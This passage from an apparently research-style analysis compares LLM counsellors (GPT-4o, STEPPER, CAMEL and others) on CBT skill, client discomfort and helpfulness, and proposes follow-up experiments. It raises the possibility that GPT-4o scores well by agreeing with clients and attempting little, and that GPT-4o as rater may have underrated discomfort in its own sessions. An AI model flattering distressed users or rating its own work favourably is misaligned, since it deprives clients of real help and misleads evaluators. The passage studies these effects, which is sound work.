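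The counsellors' average scores show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues don't report correlations across counsellors, so we calculated them from their published averages. Across all nine counsellors, including the version of STEPPER without planning, helpfulness correlates at −.94 with stuckness and −.64 with discomfort. The correlation with discomfort depends on SMILECHAT and CBT-LLM, the two Chinese models that needed machine translation and did badly on nearly every measure. Without them, the correlation with stuckness is still −.88, but the one with discomfort changes to about +.2.

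With only seven counsellors, a correlation of +.2 could reflect anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one, so it doesn't show that discomfort makes sessions more helpful. The individual scores are more informative.

| Counsellor | CBT strategy (0–6) | Intervention discomfort | Helpful reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.58 | 1.48 | 3.29 |
| STEPPER without planning | 3.15 | 1.63 | 3.19 |
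| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.35 | 1.67 | 3.16 |
| Tuned STEPPER | 4.75 | 1.71 | 3.68 |
| STEPPER before tuning | 4.69 | 1.79 | 3.66 |
| LLAMA-PSYCH8K | 4.59 | 2.03 | 3.41 |
| CAMEL | 4.49 | 2.05 | 3.33 |

The three counsellors with the lowest scores for CBT strategy also caused the least discomfort. The other four applied CBT fairly well, and among them the more skilful ones caused less discomfort. Within each group, helpfulness went down as discomfort went up. The relationship disappears only when we combine the groups, because the second group was more helpful but also caused more discomfort.

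This suggests that the discomfort score reflects both whether a counsellor tries to change anything and how well it does so. GPT-4o could then score well by attempting little, and tuned STEPPER by attempting more with some skill. The pattern is weak evidence, since some of the differences are tiny, three of the seven counsellors are versions of STEPPER, and we chose the groups after seeing the scores.

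Using a model as the rater adds further doubt, because GPT-4o rated all 14 statements in a single answer and a general impression of the session may have influenced most of the scores. This could have inflated the correlation between stuckness and helpfulness. Averages over hundreds of sessions also tend to correlate more strongly than individual answers, so the −.94 is not comparable with the −.42 found among human clients. GPT-4o may also have missed more discomfort in its own polite sessions than in the CBT models' sessions, in which case part of its advantage would not be real.

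### Discomfort as a warning

Discomfort is still not something to aim for. It can mean that a counsellor is pushing too hard, like the one who kept pressing a client to phone his estranged father, or that a suggestion doesn't suit the client's life. One therapist in Scholich and colleagues' study gave the example of some traditional families, where the father's word is final. Advising a client in such a family to reason with the father shows that the chatbot hasn't understood the situation, and the client might then stop talking.

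Human clients' answers also support treating discomfort as a mild warning. Clients who felt more discomfort reported slightly less benefit and were more likely to have held something back in the session (a correlation of .35), which could keep the therapist from finding out what was wrong. Discomfort was less closely related to seeing the therapist as a hindrance (.20), so many of these clients may not have blamed the therapist.

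STEPPER's results after preference tuning offer some evidence that a counsellor can reduce discomfort without avoiding difficult questions. The share of its questions that asked for evidence rose from 13% to 24%, yet its discomfort score fell slightly and its average for helpful reactions hardly changed. The tuning rewarded warmth and clarity as well as following the plan, so STEPPER may have learned to ask challenging questions more kindly. The fall in discomfort is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that testing clients' thoughts more often made them more uncomfortable.

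A lower discomfort score is good news for developers if the counsellor still asks as much of its clients. If the score falls because the counsellor has stopped suggesting anything difficult, clients may be losing something useful. Developers can't tell which has happened from that score alone, but the scores for stuckness and coping skills can help, as they did for the version of STEPPER without planning.

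### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful next step would be an experiment in which people talk to the same model under different instructions. Some versions would follow a CBT plan and others would not, and within each group some would tend to agree with the client while others stayed neutral. After the session, each client would complete the SRS-3-B and say which suggestion, if any, had made them uncomfortable and why. Their reasons would help distinguish clients who fear a task they consider sensible from those who find it pointless or feel pushed. Clients would also need a way to report that the model had suggested nothing.

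Researchers could then have clinicians rate how demanding each suggestion was. If GPT-4o's advantage comes from making undemanding suggestions, it should mostly disappear among equally demanding ones. If the advantage remains, GPT-4o may be better at making suggestions.

Clients may enjoy a chatbot's agreement, so they are not the best judges of whether it was too agreeable. Outsiders could judge this from the transcripts, for example with the questionnaire from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). In a test of the scale, people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher on this questionnaire than less sycophantic ones. If agreement explains the low discomfort scores, clients should feel most comfortable in the sessions that outsiders rate as most sycophantic. They should also rate those sessions as helpful on the day, without doing any better later.

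Finding out whether a lower discomfort score means more help requires a second measurement after some weeks, of symptoms and of whether clients had tried what the counsellor suggested. This would also test the idea that discomfort can be productive. If so, clients who were nervous about a sensible task should improve more than those who got only sympathy, but clients who felt pushed should not.

To check for rating errors, researchers could ask several models to predict each client's answers from the transcript. If GPT-4o predicts that people will report less discomfort with GPT-4o than with a CBT model, but they don't, the gap in the simulation was an error in the rating.

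If people's ratings vary as much as in the SRS-3-B study, such a study would need about 320 people per counsellor to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 0.23-point difference in discomfort. That is more than in any of the trials with human clients described earlier. The gap between GPT-4o and CAMEL was larger, at 0.57 points, so about 50 people per counsellor would be enough to test whether it exists outside the simulation.
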